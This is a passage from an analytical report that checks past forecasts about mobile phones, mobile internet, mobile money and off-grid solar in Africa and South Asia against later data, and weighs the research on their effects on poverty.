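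The GSMA's estimates are much larger. According to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), it estimates that the mobile industry contributed 240 billion dollars to Africa's economy in 2025, or 7.8 per cent of GDP. That figure measures the industry's size and is weak evidence of how much poorer Africa would have been without phones, since people would have spent some of the money on other things.

### Internet forecasts for 2025

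When Aker and Mbiti were writing, fewer than 4.2 per cent of Africans had internet access. Home broadband ran over telephone lines that hardly anyone had, and Aker and Mbiti thought 3G networks were more promising. In 2013 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, projected in *Lions go digital* that in 2025 Africa would have 600 million internet users, 360 million smartphones and 75 billion dollars a year in online sales.

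McKinsey's forecast of 600 million internet users in Africa was about right. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts internet use at 36 per cent in its Africa region, which has about 1.25 billion people. The region leaves out Egypt, Algeria, Morocco and several other African countries, which have about 300 million people between them. ITU counts these countries among the Arab States, where 70 per cent of people are online. If they match that average, the whole continent has about 660 million users. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the Arab States include rich Gulf countries.

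*Fracture numérique* (Camara, 2026) cites a GSMA estimate that 28 per cent of Africans, about 430 million people, used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2025, against 66 per cent of people in the rest of the world. ITU's count of 600 million users is higher because it includes people who borrow a phone or go online some other way.

The forecast of 360 million smartphones probably came true, since it required about five in six of those 430 million people to have one, and few people go online with anything simpler. ITU and the GSMA count people and networks, so their data don't show whether online sales reached 75 billion dollars.

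In 2011 the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO had set up the year before to promote fast internet access, called for 60 per cent of the world and 15 per cent of people in the least developed countries to be online by 2015. ITU estimated that 43 per cent and just under 10 per cent were online in 2015. In 2018 the commission set new targets of 75 and 35 per cent for 2025, and ITU's figures for that year are 74 and 34 per cent. The world came much closer to the second set of targets partly because they were less ambitious. The first global target required the share of people online to nearly double in four years, while the second required it to rise from about half to three-quarters in seven.

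Poorer countries have struggled to meet the commission's target for entry-level broadband to cost no more than 2 per cent of average income by 2025. Nairametrics (2025) reports that in 2024 a basic mobile plan with 2 gigabytes a month cost 4.2 per cent of average income in the typical African country, the highest figure of any ITU region. In the least developed countries, a typical mobile data plan still cost 6.1 per cent of average income in 2026, compared with 1.2 per cent worldwide.

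### Covered but offline

According to GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026), mobile broadband networks reach 92 per cent of Africans, and 28 per cent use mobile internet on a device of their own. That leaves 8 per cent who live where there is no signal, which the GSMA calls the coverage gap, and 64 per cent who have a signal but do not use mobile internet on their own device, which it calls the usage gap.

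Ten years ago the main problem in Africa was coverage. Excluding the Mediterranean countries, about 50 per cent of people had no coverage in 2014 and about 25 per cent had none in 2019. For the whole continent, the figure in the GSMA's June 2026 report was 9 per cent, according to allAfrica. Coverage has therefore grown by about 41 percentage points since 2014, while use has grown by at most 28 points. Coverage figures, like those behind the WIPO working paper's claim that poorer countries had overtaken richer ones, are therefore a bad guide to use.

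The GSMA attributes the usage gap mainly to the cost of devices, a lack of digital skills and a shortage of relevant content. The GSMA's members sell data, so it has a reason to stress handsets over data prices, but other figures also suggest that devices matter. Odendaal (2026), in *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*, gives ITU estimates that 66 per cent of Africans own a mobile phone and 36 per cent use the internet. So at least roughly 30 per cent own a phone but are offline, many of them probably with a basic model that can only call and text.

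Price matters too, especially for people who earn less than the average. If a plan costs 4.2 per cent of average income, someone who earns a third of the average would spend more than 12 per cent of their income on it. Many low earners live in the countryside. In low-income countries only 14 per cent of rural people are online, about a third of the urban rate, according to Tech Africa News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025).

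The people who are online also use much less data. ITU's 2026 estimates compare high-income and low-income countries:

| Measure | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People who live within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% |
| Mobile data per subscription each month | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

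Monthly use of 3.4 gigabytes covers about four hours of video at ordinary quality, or a great many text messages. The gap in data use is wider per person than per subscription, because low-income countries have 56 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people, against 99 worldwide. If high-income countries have at least the world average, the average person there uses at least ten times as much mobile data as the average person in a low-income country. These figures leave out fixed lines at home and at work, which provide much of the internet use in high-income countries.

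Newer networks are spreading unevenly as well. WIPO reports that 5G covered 74 per cent of Europeans and 12 per cent of Africans in 2025. *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026* (Baburajan, 2026) gives the GSMA's estimates for Africa as 15 per cent for 5G and 83 per cent for 4G. For most Africans, 4G would be enough if they could afford a phone and data.

### What countries did not skip

A mobile phone's connection is wireless only as far as the nearest tower. From there, a call or a web page usually travels through the country's main network, much of it fibre-optic cable. Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of data traffic between countries, and WIPO counts 597 such cable systems worldwide.

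Countries with few undersea cables suffer more when one breaks, because they have fewer other routes for their traffic. A country with only two or three routes may go offline for days. In March 2024, ten African countries, mostly in the west and south, had major internet outages after four undersea cables failed. A few months later, cuts to two more cables interrupted service in East Africa. Ships' anchors and fishing nets cause most cable damage.

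Mobile phone towers need electricity, and around 2010 most base stations in sub-Saharan Africa ran on diesel generators because the public supply was too unreliable. Generators let operators go ahead without waiting for the grid, but operators had to buy and transport the fuel, and customers still needed somewhere to charge their phones. In its 2008 report on technology, the World Bank warned that phones and broadband are of little use without reliable power, and that a country's older infrastructure affects whether new technology spreads. This was too pessimistic about basic phones, which spread well beyond the electricity grid in Africa. It was closer to the truth about the internet, which needs better phones, more charging and a more reliable network.

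Most poorer countries have done without fixed broadband, but it is doubtful whether mobile networks have replaced it. A basic fixed connection cost 15 per cent of average income in the typical African country in 2024, so few households could afford one. Mobile networks handle messages and payments well, and some payments need only a basic phone and no internet connection. Offices, hospitals and companies that move large amounts of data need a steadier connection. WIPO finds that countries with both fixed and mobile broadband produce more patents than countries with weaker networks. Richer countries tend to have both and to patent more anyway, so this doesn't show that fixed lines cause invention.

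The best evidence on the value of cables comes from *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), by the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen. The study used data from 12 countries to compare places before and after new undersea cables reached the coast. Places close to the national cable network got much faster internet. Places further away did not, so the study used them to estimate what would have happened without it. Employment rose clearly in the connected places, and not simply because jobs moved there from neighbouring areas. Mobile networks brought Africans online without a landline at home, but some of the largest measured gains came from the expensive cables that those networks did not replace.

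### Scores on the four tests

Arrival is the easiest test to score, except in the case of Safaricom's forecast of three million subscribers in Kenya by 2020. The forecast passes because the actual number was far higher, but that also makes it a poor forecast. The targets of the Maitland and Broadband commissions are not strictly forecasts, so they don't count towards a base rate.

The benefit column is the weakest because few forecasters put a number on the gain from phones. The enthusiasts' promise that phones would end poverty was a slogan, and the market studies measured gains that nobody had forecast.

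| Test | Mobile phones | Mobile internet |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Pass. Safaricom's figure was far too low; the GSMA's for 2020 was about 6 per cent too high | Pass on ITU's count of users, fail on the GSMA's narrower one |
| Skipping | Pass for household landlines in Africa; China built both networks | Partial. People skipped the home connection, but their countries still needed fibre, undersea cables and power |
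| Use | Fail. 57 per cent of people in low-income countries own a phone, against more than 95 per cent in high-income ones | Fail. Low-income countries use about a sixth as much data per subscription, and most Africans with a signal are offline |
| Benefit | Partial. Clear gains in some markets, weaker evidence for whole economies | Partial. Jobs grew where fast cables arrived; McKinsey's sales forecast remains unscored |

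## Did mobile money spread as forecast, and did it reduce poverty?

Mobile money spread widely in parts of Africa and in Bangladesh, but later and to fewer people than in the best-known forecasts. Its clearest benefit is that poor families can send each other money cheaply, especially in bad times. The evidence that it reduced poverty across a whole country comes mainly from one study of Kenya, and later trials only partly support it.

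Mobile money is an account that a customer runs from a phone, usually with a telephone company. The GSMA counts a service as mobile money only if people without a bank account can use it and if it has agents who handle cash outside bank branches, according to the association's yearly survey, *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026). A bank's own app does not count, and some forecasts look much more accurate if such apps are included.

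### How M-Pesa works

Safaricom launched M-Pesa in Kenya in 2007. To send 1,000 shillings to her mother in a village, a cleaner in Nairobi might first go to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who has already bought electronic money by paying ordinary money into a bank account. She gives him 1,000 shillings in cash, and he transfers the same amount from his electronic balance to hers. He doesn't risk going unpaid, because he has only swapped one kind of money for another.

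She then opens a text menu on her phone, which works on even the cheapest model and without an internet connection. She chooses to send money and types in her mother's number, the amount and a secret PIN. Safaricom lowers her balance, raises her mother's and texts both of them. Her mother shows identification to an agent in the village, sends him the electronic money and takes the cash. Safaricom charges for many transfers and withdrawals and pays agents a commission. The company says 57.8 per cent of M-Pesa transactions in the year to March 2026 were free, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

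A trustee holds the money behind these balances in trust for customers at commercial banks, separately from Safaricom's own funds, so every electronic shilling is backed by a shilling in the bank. Customers earn no interest on an ordinary M-Pesa balance. A new Kenyan bill could let operators invest the funds, but it is unclear who would get the income (Ngugi, 2026, *New Bill Could Let M-Pesa and Airtel Money Invest Customer Funds*).

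M-Pesa needs many agents with enough cash and electronic money, because an agent who runs out of either has to turn customers away. Safaricom built its network cheaply by using existing shops. Ignacio Mas and Dan Radcliffe's *Mobile Payments go Viral* compares 16,900 M-Pesa shops in Kenya with 840 bank branches and 1,510 cash machines. By January 2010, less than three years after launch, 9 million customers had registered.

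### Forecasts that were too high

In 2009 CGAP, a research group housed at the World Bank, worked with the GSMA and McKinsey on the first estimate of how many people without bank accounts would use mobile money, covering 147 developing countries. CGAP (2009) announced that as many as 364 million poor people without bank accounts would use it by 2012. About 45 million did at the time, according to McKinsey's *Capturing the promise of mobile banking in emerging markets*, so the forecast implied an eightfold rise in three years. McKinsey made the forecast conditional on how well mobile operators performed.

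The actual number was far lower than forecast. The GSMA's survey for 2012 counted about 82 million registered customers, some of whom had bank accounts, and about 30 million were active in June of that year. mobiForge's *Fighting poverty with mobile money* reports a much higher CGAP estimate of 238 million registered customers at the end of 2010, but that figure seems to include other kinds of banking without branches. Storchi reports that in 2024 almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries relied on mobile money as their only formal account, about half the number forecast for 2012. That count leaves out people who started with mobile money and have since opened bank accounts.

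The same organisations were much more cautious about what their own programmes would achieve. A GSMA programme with the Gates Foundation aimed to reach 20 million people without bank accounts by 2012. CGAP's *Mobile Banking* (2008) promised services for 25 million people in 20 countries by the same year. The estimate of 364 million was for a market that both wanted operators to enter, so they had the same motive for optimism as Flyvbjerg's promoters.

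The forecast by Vodacom, Safaricom's sister company in South Africa, was further off. Vodacom launched M-Pesa there in August 2010 and expected 10 million users within three years, according to TechCentral's *Vodacom aims for 10m M-Pesa users* (2010). The country had only 13 million people without bank accounts, and by May 2011 Vodacom had registered just over 100,000 users (TechCentral, 2011). Bizcommunity reported that Vodacom later confirmed 1.2 million sign-ups, or 12 per cent of the target.

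In 2014 Vodacom relaunched M-Pesa with a different bank and again forecast 10 million subscribers, this time within five years (McLeod 2014, *Vodacom banks on M-Pesa relaunch*). Vodacom closed the service in 2016, when it had about 76,000 active users.

McKinsey's 2016 report *Digital finance for all* covered all phone and internet finance, including bank accounts. It estimated that by 2025 digital finance could give 1.6 billion more people in emerging economies an account, create 95 million jobs and raise GDP by 3.7 trillion dollars, or 6 per cent. The first estimate was close to correct on a generous count. Data from the World Bank's Global Findex, a survey of how adults use financial services, imply that about 3.3 billion adults had an account in 2014 and about 4.8 billion in 2024. But the number without one fell only from about 2 billion to 1.3 billion, because the adult population grew.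 Much of the increase in accounts also came from a government campaign to open bank accounts in India. The job and GDP estimates compare the world with one in which digital finance did not spread, so nobody can check them directly.

In their foundation's *2015 Gates Annual Letter*, Bill and Melinda Gates predicted that 2 billion people who had no bank account at the time would be storing money and making payments with their phones by 2030. They also expected mobile money providers to offer interest-bearing savings, credit and insurance by then.

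In 2024 about 15 per cent of the world's adults had a mobile money account, according to the World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025). That is roughly 925 million people, many of whom also have bank accounts. Storchi counts 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025, but customers used only 593 million of them in a given month. If active accounts keep growing at last year's 15 per cent, there will be about 1.2 billion at the end of 2030. The forecast will probably fail if it means mobile money alone, but it could still come true if it includes people who have since opened bank accounts and pay from them by phone.

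The forecast about services is proving more accurate, at least in the number of products on offer. Of the providers the GSMA surveyed, 52 offered credit in 2025, 47 offered savings and 43 offered insurance. Most of the credit is very small, and nearly 80 per cent of lenders offer loans of up to 20 dollars. Ndege (2026) reports in *Why M-PESA sees Kenya's next financial gap in credit* that M-Pesa now considers lending harder than moving money.

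Safaricom's 1999 phone forecast was far too low, but the mobile money forecasts were too high, apparently because forecasters expected other countries to follow Kenya.

### Why Kenya succeeded and South Africa and India did not

Safaricom had about 60 per cent of Kenya's mobile customers when M-Pesa began, and over 80 per cent three years later, according to TechCentral's *With M-Pesa, Vodacom takes aim at cellular rivals* (2010). Size helps because transfers are easiest between customers of the same company. If transfers paired people at random, a company with 60 per cent of the market would serve both sender and receiver in 36 per cent of cases, while one with 20 per cent, roughly Vodafone's share in India, would do so in 4 per cent. However, Vodacom was the largest operator in South Africa, with about half the market, so size cannot explain why M-Pesa failed there.

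Kenya's central bank let Safaricom start without a banking licence, as long as it kept customers' money in trust. In South Africa, Vodacom needed a licensed bank as a partner and chose Nedbank. India's central bank was stricter. It wanted banks to lead, and for years it did not let customers withdraw cash from wallets offered by telephone companies and other non-banks. Global Voices' *M-banking going where no bank has gone before* (2009) cited India as a country where bankers and regulators had held mobile money back. Vodafone partnered with an Indian bank to launch M-Pesa there in 2013, and had given it up by early 2020.

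Mobile money can still spread under rules that favour banks. Bangladesh's largest provider, bKash, is a subsidiary of a bank, and less than four years after its launch it was processing about 2 million transactions a day, according to the Gates Foundation. But bKash could use ordinary shops to take in and pay out cash, which India did not allow the telephone companies' wallets to do.

Mobile money faced more competition from existing banks in South Africa than in Kenya. Only about one Kenyan adult in five used a bank in 2006, and a worker who wanted to send money home might have to give it to a bus driver. Most South African adults already had bank accounts, and supermarkets sold money transfers at the till. Vodacom nevertheless copied the Kenyan service in 2010. Herman Singh, the Vodacom executive who ran the relaunch, told MIT Technology Review that this "carbon clone" did not suit South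 African customers.

Successful mobile money services also had more agents than failed ones. When M-Pesa operated in ten countries, more than 100,000 of its 186,000 agents were in Kenya, according to MIT Technology Review. Storchi reports that Tanzania had 2,757 mobile money agents in 2008 and 280,675 in 2016, after its regulator licensed companies other than banks and stopped operators from tying agents to a single service. But agents may follow customers as much as attract them, since a shopkeeper has little reason to serve a network that nobody uses.

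Kenya, Tanzania and Bangladesh had few convenient ways to send money and dense networks of shops that handled cash. South Africa had more convenient ways to send money, and India's telephone companies could not build a dense network of shops. Five countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and chance also helped M-Pesa in Kenya. The service was still new when violence after the December 2007 election closed many banks and kept people at home, just as they badly needed to send each other money.

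Governments can also slow a service that has already succeeded. Ghana introduced a 1.5 per cent tax on electronic transfers in May 2022, and many people used mobile money less or split their payments in response. The government cut the tax to 1 per cent in 2023 and abolished it in 2025.

### Phone payments that run on bank accounts

India and Brazil got mass phone payments without mobile money. Since 2016 Indians have used the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a system that connects the country's banks. A customer links a bank account to an app, scans a shop's printed code or enters a phone number, and types a PIN. UPI then moves the money from the customer's bank account to the shop's within seconds. The money stays in the banking system, so UPI needs no agents to hold electronic balances. By August 2025 it was handling 20 billion payments a month.

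Brazil's central bank launched a similar system, Pix, in November 2020 and made the larger banks join. By 2024, 96 per cent of Brazilian adults used it, and it processed 63.4 billion payments worth 4.5 trillion dollars, according to Storchi. Mobile money services worldwide handled 2.1 trillion dollars in 2025.

The payment systems in India and Brazil spread so fast because most adults already had bank accounts. In India, the share of adults with an account rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to about 80 per cent in 2017, mainly because the government got banks to open hundreds of millions of free accounts for people who had none. The systems let shops skip card machines by taking payments with a printed code, but they still relied on banks.

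Banks in Kenya are also gaining ground on mobile money. Kenya had 53.4 million mobile money subscriptions in 2026, more than one for every adult, according to Capital FM's *Mobile money users in Kenya rise by 2mn to 53.4mn* (2026). But Kajilwa, in *Why banks are slowly winning the turf war against mobile money*, reports that mobile money transactions fell by 30 per cent in 2025 as Kenyans turned to ways of paying that do not involve agents. That figure probably covers only transactions made through agents, because Storchi finds that the value of mobile money transactions across East Africa rose by 23 per cent that year.

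### Did M-Pesa lift Kenyans out of poverty?

The best-known evidence is a 2016 paper in *Science* by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack, *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than 1.25 dollars per person a day. They also estimated that 185,000 women had moved from farming into business or shopkeeping as their main work.

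M-Pesa's users were richer and better educated than other people to begin with, so Suri and Jack studied the spread of its agents instead of comparing users with non-users. They first interviewed about 3,000 households in 2008 and followed them until 2014, when about 1,600 remained in the sample. For each household, they counted the agents that had opened within a kilometre in the first years of the service. In 2014, households that had gained more agents nearby were consuming more than similar households that had gained fewer, and the difference was larger where a woman headed the household.

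This design is reliable only if agents did not open in places that were about to grow richer anyway. Suri and Jack's 2014 paper on the same survey used older data on rural households and found no sign that the places that later gained agents had already been pulling ahead. Still, shopkeepers choose where to open, and the loss of nearly half the sample is a weakness if the families who moved away fared differently. The 2 per cent figure also comes from applying the difference between better and worse served places to the whole country, and everyone in the sample could use M-Pesa to some extent.

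The earlier paper gives the most convincing reason why M-Pesa might reduce poverty. When illness, job loss or a bad harvest struck, households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by about 7 per cent, while those with it hardly cut theirs, because relatives and friends sent them money. This money can keep a family from having to sell a cow or take a child out of school.

Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere criticized the 2016 study in the *Review of African Political Economy* in 2019. They mainly objected that Suri and Jack counted the women who started businesses but ignored the businesses that closed. If a woman opens a vegetable stall where there are already ten, much of her income may be money the other ten would have earned. They also argued that the study left out the debts many Kenyans had taken on through their phones and the profits that went to Safaricom's foreign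 shareholders.

Competition weakens the claim about women's occupations more than the claim about poverty. Suri and Jack measured the consumption of whole households in a random sample that could include the owners of competing stalls. Losses in the same neighbourhood therefore already lower their estimate, but losses further away do not. The profits matter to Kenya as a whole but are no reason to doubt that the households consumed more.

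The objection about debt has grown stronger, since Kenyans now borrow heavily by phone. Storchi reports that 32 per cent of Kenyan adults borrowed from a mobile money provider in 2024, and that they made up 86 per cent of formal borrowers. In 2019 the consultancy MicroSave reported that lenders had blacklisted about 2.7 million Kenyans in three years, some 400,000 of them over debts of less than two dollars. But the loans can also help. Suri, Prashant Bharadwaj and Jack compared people just above and just below the credit score needed for a loan from M-Shwari, a service that runs on M-Pesa. Those who qualified were about 6 percentage points less likely to go without meals, medicine or other necessities after a setback.

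The share of Kenyans below the national poverty line fell by about ten percentage points between 2005–06 and 2015–16. If the estimate of 2 per cent is right, M-Pesa contributed a lot for a single product, but most of the fall would have come from other causes. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different poverty lines.

### What the trials found

The clearest results come from three randomised trials. Researchers decided by lot who got the service, so agents' choices about where to open could not bias the results.

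In rural Mozambique, Cátia Batista and Pedro Vicente arranged for mobile money agents to start working in half of 102 places that had no mobile money. Families there received more money from relatives after floods and other setbacks, and their consumption held up better. More people also left for the cities, and those who stayed invested less in their farms. Mobile money helped protect families from setbacks, partly by making it easier to leave farming, whereas some enthusiasts had expected a rural business boom.

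Christina Wieser and colleagues randomised the rollout of mobile money agents in northern Uganda. In places far from a bank, the share of households with very low food security fell from about 63 to 47 per cent, and the share of people working for themselves outside farming rose from 3.4 to 6.4 per cent. The trial found no effect on savings, farm output or poverty itself. Wieser and colleagues measured results after a fairly short time, whereas Suri and Jack looked for effects over six years.

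The most direct evidence on poverty comes from a trial in Bangladesh. Jean Lee, Jonathan Morduch and colleagues studied about 800 very poor rural families, each with a member who had moved to Dhaka, and taught a random half of them to use bKash, a mobile money service. The migrants sent more money home, the families consumed about 7.5 per cent more and extreme poverty fell. But the migrants, who worked in garment factories and similar jobs, reported worse health, and part of the families' gain came from their effort. The trial covered only families who already had someone in the city to send them money.

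The slides for the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) also cite a trial in Niger in which women who received aid by phone spent more on nutritious food and had more say at home. They mention Kenyan women merchants who invested more in their businesses after receiving a basic account. That result appears to come from an older experiment with accounts at a village bank, so it supports the case for accounts in general but not for bypassing banks.

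Surveys of whole populations look less encouraging. *Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in low- and middle-income countries, the share of adults with an account rose by 6 percentage points between 2021 and 2024, and the share who saved through one rose by 16 points to 40 per cent. Yet 56 per cent said they could raise emergency money within 30 days, the same as in 2021 (BusinessDay). Prices rose sharply in those years, so people might have been worse off without accounts.

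### Scores on the four tests

Use is the hardest test to apply because people in rich countries pay by card and bank transfer and have little need for mobile money, so the fairest comparison is the share of ordinary spending that people do electronically. According to Storchi's figures, 56 billion dollars circulated between mobile money users in December 2025. That was about 94 dollars per active account, of which about 25 dollars went to shops and other merchants. Customers withdrew 76 cents in cash for every dollar of cash they deposited, so many still use mobile money mainly to send cash.

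Klapper and colleagues found that 40 per cent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, up from 27 per cent in 2021. Half of these account holders, or 20 per cent of all adults, had no other account, so they have skipped banks so far.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Fail | The 2009 forecast was more than four times the number of registered customers, and Vodacom missed its South African forecast twice. McKinsey's figure for accounts of all kinds came close on a generous count. The Gates forecast runs to 2030 |
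| Skipping | Partial | Half of mobile money users in sub-Saharan Africa have no bank account, but banks still hold the money behind their balances. India and Brazil built phone payments on bank accounts |
| Use | Fail | Customers use about a quarter of registered accounts in a given month, and spend little through them in shops. Kenya is an exception |
| Benefit | Partial | Families cope better with setbacks, and consumption rose in Kenya and Bangladesh. The trial in Uganda found no effect on poverty, and nobody can check the forecast gains in jobs and GDP |

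## Did solar power let poorer countries do without the electricity grid?

In most poorer countries, solar power has supplemented the electricity grid rather than replaced it. Small solar kits have provided light and phone charging to perhaps a few hundred million people the grid doesn't reach, fewer than several forecasts predicted. The most striking recent surge in solar power, in Pakistan, came largely from households and businesses that were already connected to the grid and wanted to buy less electricity from it.

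### From a lantern to a solar farm

The largest solar devices have about a billion times the power of the smallest. A panel's wattage is what it produces in full sun, so a 10-watt panel gives roughly 50 watt-hours on a day with five hours of strong sun. The sizes of lanterns, kits and home systems below come from the World Bank's *Off-Grid Solar Market Trends Report 2020*.

| Type | Typical size | What it can run |
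|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Under 3 watts | One light, and a phone charger on the larger models |
| Multi-light kit | 3 to 11 watts | Several lights and a phone charger |
| Solar home system | 11 to a few hundred watts | Three or four lights, a phone and a radio; from about 21 watts, an efficient television |
| Mini-grid | Often tens to hundreds of kilowatts, shared by a village | Fridges, grain mills and power tools |
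| Rooftop panels behind the grid | Several kilowatts for a house, far more for a factory | Air conditioners, pumps and machinery, with the grid as a backup |
| Solar farm | One to more than 2,000 megawatts | Whatever the grid supplies, since it feeds the grid |

Solar farms need a grid, and rooftop systems usually depend on one, so only the other four could let a country skip it. How far they do so depends on how much electricity counts as access. International agencies use a scale from Tier 0 to Tier 5 and count people as having access from Tier 1. *Tracking SDG7* (2026), from SEforALL, an organisation that promotes universal energy access, gives the minimum for each tier. Tier 1 is 3 watts for four hours a day, or 12 watt-hours a day. Tier 2 is 50 watts and 200 watt-hours a day. Tier 5 is 2,000 watts for 23 hours a day and 8,219 watt-hours a day, about 685 times as much energy as Tier 1.

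A Tier 1 household uses 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, which a 2,000-watt heater would use in just over two hours. Many solar lanterns supply less than that. Solar home systems generally supply Tier 1 or Tier 2, and almost everyone at Tier 3 or above gets power from a mini-grid or the main grid.

Mobile money helped the larger kits to spread. Under the pay-as-you-go model, a customer makes a down payment, takes the system home and pays the rest in instalments, usually by phone, over six months to eight years. The company can switch the system off remotely if the customer misses an instalment, which allows the company to lend to people with no credit history. In the first half of 2019 the main companies sold about three-quarters of their home systems this way.

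### Forecasts for solar kits

In the best-known forecast, from March 2016, the World Bank and the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance, working with the off-grid solar trade association GOGLA, expected solar products to reach 99 million households without grid access by 2020 (Lighting Global, *Launch Of 2016 World Bank Group / Bloomberg Off-Grid Solar Market Trends Report*, 2016). That was up from 25 million in 2015, and the forecast included households that used solar only as a secondary source (pv magazine, *99 million households may be powered off-grid by 2020*).

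At first sight, the forecast was close. The World Bank estimated that 84 million off-grid solar products were in use in mid-2019, serving 420 million people. Two years after the forecast date, Lighting Global's *70 Million People Gained Energy via Off-Grid Solar Despite COVID* (2022) put the number at 490 million people, or about 98 million households of five.

But the counting method had probably changed. AFSIA's *2018 Off-Grid Solar Market Trends Report* gives 73 million households for 2017, nearly three times the 2015 figure, even though the World Bank reports that yearly sales slipped in the run-up to 2017. Most likely, the later counts added the cheap unbranded products that make up most of the market. GOGLA's *Global Off Grid Solar Market Report H2 2018* uses a narrower count and gives 108 million people at the end of 2018, or about 22 million households. If the 2016 forecasters meant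 branded products, their forecast was about four times too high.

They also expected 15 million households to have a solar-powered television by 2020 and 7 million a solar-powered fan. In the year to mid-2019, GOGLA's members and other affiliated companies sold little more than a million appliances of all kinds. Nobody counts sales of unbranded appliances, but they would have had to be very large for that forecast to have been right.

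The 2018 edition is easier to score, because the broad method of counting was already in place. It forecast that 740 million people would have better access to energy through off-grid solar by 2022, according to Lighting Global's *Global Off Grid Solar Market Report H2 2017* (2018). The actual figure was 490 million, a third lower. The number had grown by 130 million from a starting point of 360 million, instead of the expected 380 million.

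Solar kits met one target 11 years early. In 2009 the World Bank's Lighting Africa programme aimed to reach 250 million people by 2030, and the industry passed that number in 2019. However, 45 per cent of the 420 million users in 2019 had a product too small for Tier 1, the lowest level of service that the World Bank counts as electricity access. Without them, the total was about 231 million, which is below the target.

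Two forecasts for 2030 are still open. The World Bank projected in 2020 that 823 million people would use off-grid solar. IFC (2022), the World Bank's private-sector arm, presented a projection of 624 million people at Tier 1 or above. The second looks achievable. *Access to Electricity*, a chapter by the World Bank's energy programme, ESMAP, in the 2026 report on the United Nations energy goal, estimates that off-grid solar served 449 million people at Tier 1 or 2 in 2024, up by 64 million in a year. At that rate the number would pass 624 million in 2027.

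That estimate depends heavily on an assumption. ESMAP starts from the sales of affiliated companies and scales them up by assuming those companies have 29 per cent of the market, a share it takes from household surveys. ESMAP and GOGLA's *Off-Grid Solar Market Trends Report 2026* (2026) counts 98 million people at Tier 1 or above in 2025 for affiliated products alone. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) counts only people living off the grid with quality-checked home systems, and puts the number at 31 million for 2024. Because estimates range from 31 million to 449 million, the same forecast can look right or badly wrong depending on which estimate is used to judge it.

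Companies' own pledges fared worse. In 2015 Off Grid Electric joined the Tanzanian government in a plan to put solar power in a million homes there by the end of 2017. By then the company had fewer than 200,000 customers across all the countries where it operated. The Kenyan company M-KOPA aimed for a million homes by 2018 and had reached about 600,000 early that year. Both firms were raising money when they set these targets, as Vodacom's managers were when they promised ten million M-Pesa users.

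### Mini-grids and the half billion

Mini-grids come closest to a real substitute for the main grid, because they can supply Tier 4 electricity (800 watts for at least 16 hours a day). *Mini Grids for Half a Billion People*, a World Bank handbook, calculated that about 217,000 mini-grids would be the cheapest way to supply up to 490 million people by 2030. Like UNCTAD's calculation about off-grid solar in Malawi, this identified the cheapest plan and did not forecast what would be built. In Malawi, only 16 per cent of people had electricity of any kind in 2024.

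The handbook's 2022 edition projected that, at the pace then, developers would add about 44,800 mini-grids by 2030, serving 80 million people. ESMAP still relies on the 2022 count of 21,500 mini-grids, about half of them solar, serving nearly 48 million people. It lists another 29,400 in planning, for some 35 million people. IRENA's *Off-Grid Renewable* found that renewable mini-grids served at least 9 million people in 2016. IRENA's figure for 2024 was 13.7 million, up 0.4 per cent from 2023. Even if developers build everything now planned, mini-grids will serve less than a fifth of the half billion by 2030.

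Money is the main obstacle to mini-grids. ESMAP estimates that public funds have to cover about 60 per cent of the cost of a connection. A private developer also risks the main grid arriving with cheaper, subsidised power before the equipment has paid for itself.

### Who is still without power

In 2024, 655 million people had no electricity, down from 1,141 million in 2010. About 95 per cent of the fall was in Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa the number hardly changed, from 565 to 563 million, because new connections barely kept pace with population growth. SEforALL projects that 644 million people will still lack electricity in 2030, the year by which governments had aimed to achieve universal access.

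Asia's gains in electricity access came mainly from power lines. *Tracking SDG 7*, by the IEA, IRENA, UNSD, World Bank and WHO, attributes the progress in Central and Southern Asia to grid expansion, cross-border power trading and rising incomes. Worldwide, the number of people with electricity rose by about 1.7 billion between 2010 and 2024. About 65 per cent of off-grid solar customers had no other supply, and the others bought a system as a backup. Applying that share to ESMAP's generous count gives around 290 million first-time users, roughly a sixth of the increase.

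Bangladesh had the world's largest programme of solar home systems. From 2003 onwards it installed about 4 million, serving some 20 million people, while the government was also extending the grid. As the grid reached the villages, demand for the solar systems collapsed. By 2024, 99.5 per cent of Bangladeshis had electricity. Solar gave those families power several years earlier, but the country did not skip the grid.

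Price limits the spread of off-grid solar. ESMAP and GOGLA estimate that about a third of households without electricity could pay for a basic home system in instalments using up to 5 per cent of their spending, and another third could do so with 5 to 10 per cent. Reaching the 398 million people for whom off-grid solar is the cheapest option would take about 2.9 billion dollars a year from 2027 to 2030. Companies in the sector raised 315 million dollars in 2025, and they still lose money in most countries where they operate.

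Very small lights have nevertheless changed daily life more than you would guess from the access figures. The number of people who light their homes mainly with kerosene, other fuel lamps or burning wood fell from about 1.2 billion in 2000 to 200 million in 2024. That is less than a third of the number without electricity, so most people the agencies count as having no power must have some other light, such as a battery torch or a solar lantern.

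### What the trials found

Michaël Aklin and three colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,281 households in Uttar Pradesh, India, published in 2017. A company offered to build tiny solar microgrids in randomly chosen villages, giving each subscriber a couple of LED lights and a phone charger for about 100 rupees a month. Within a year, the share of households with electricity was 29 to 36 percentage points higher where the company made the offer, and households there spent 47 to 49 rupees a month less on black-market kerosene. The researchers found no clear change in savings, new businesses, or time spent working or studying.

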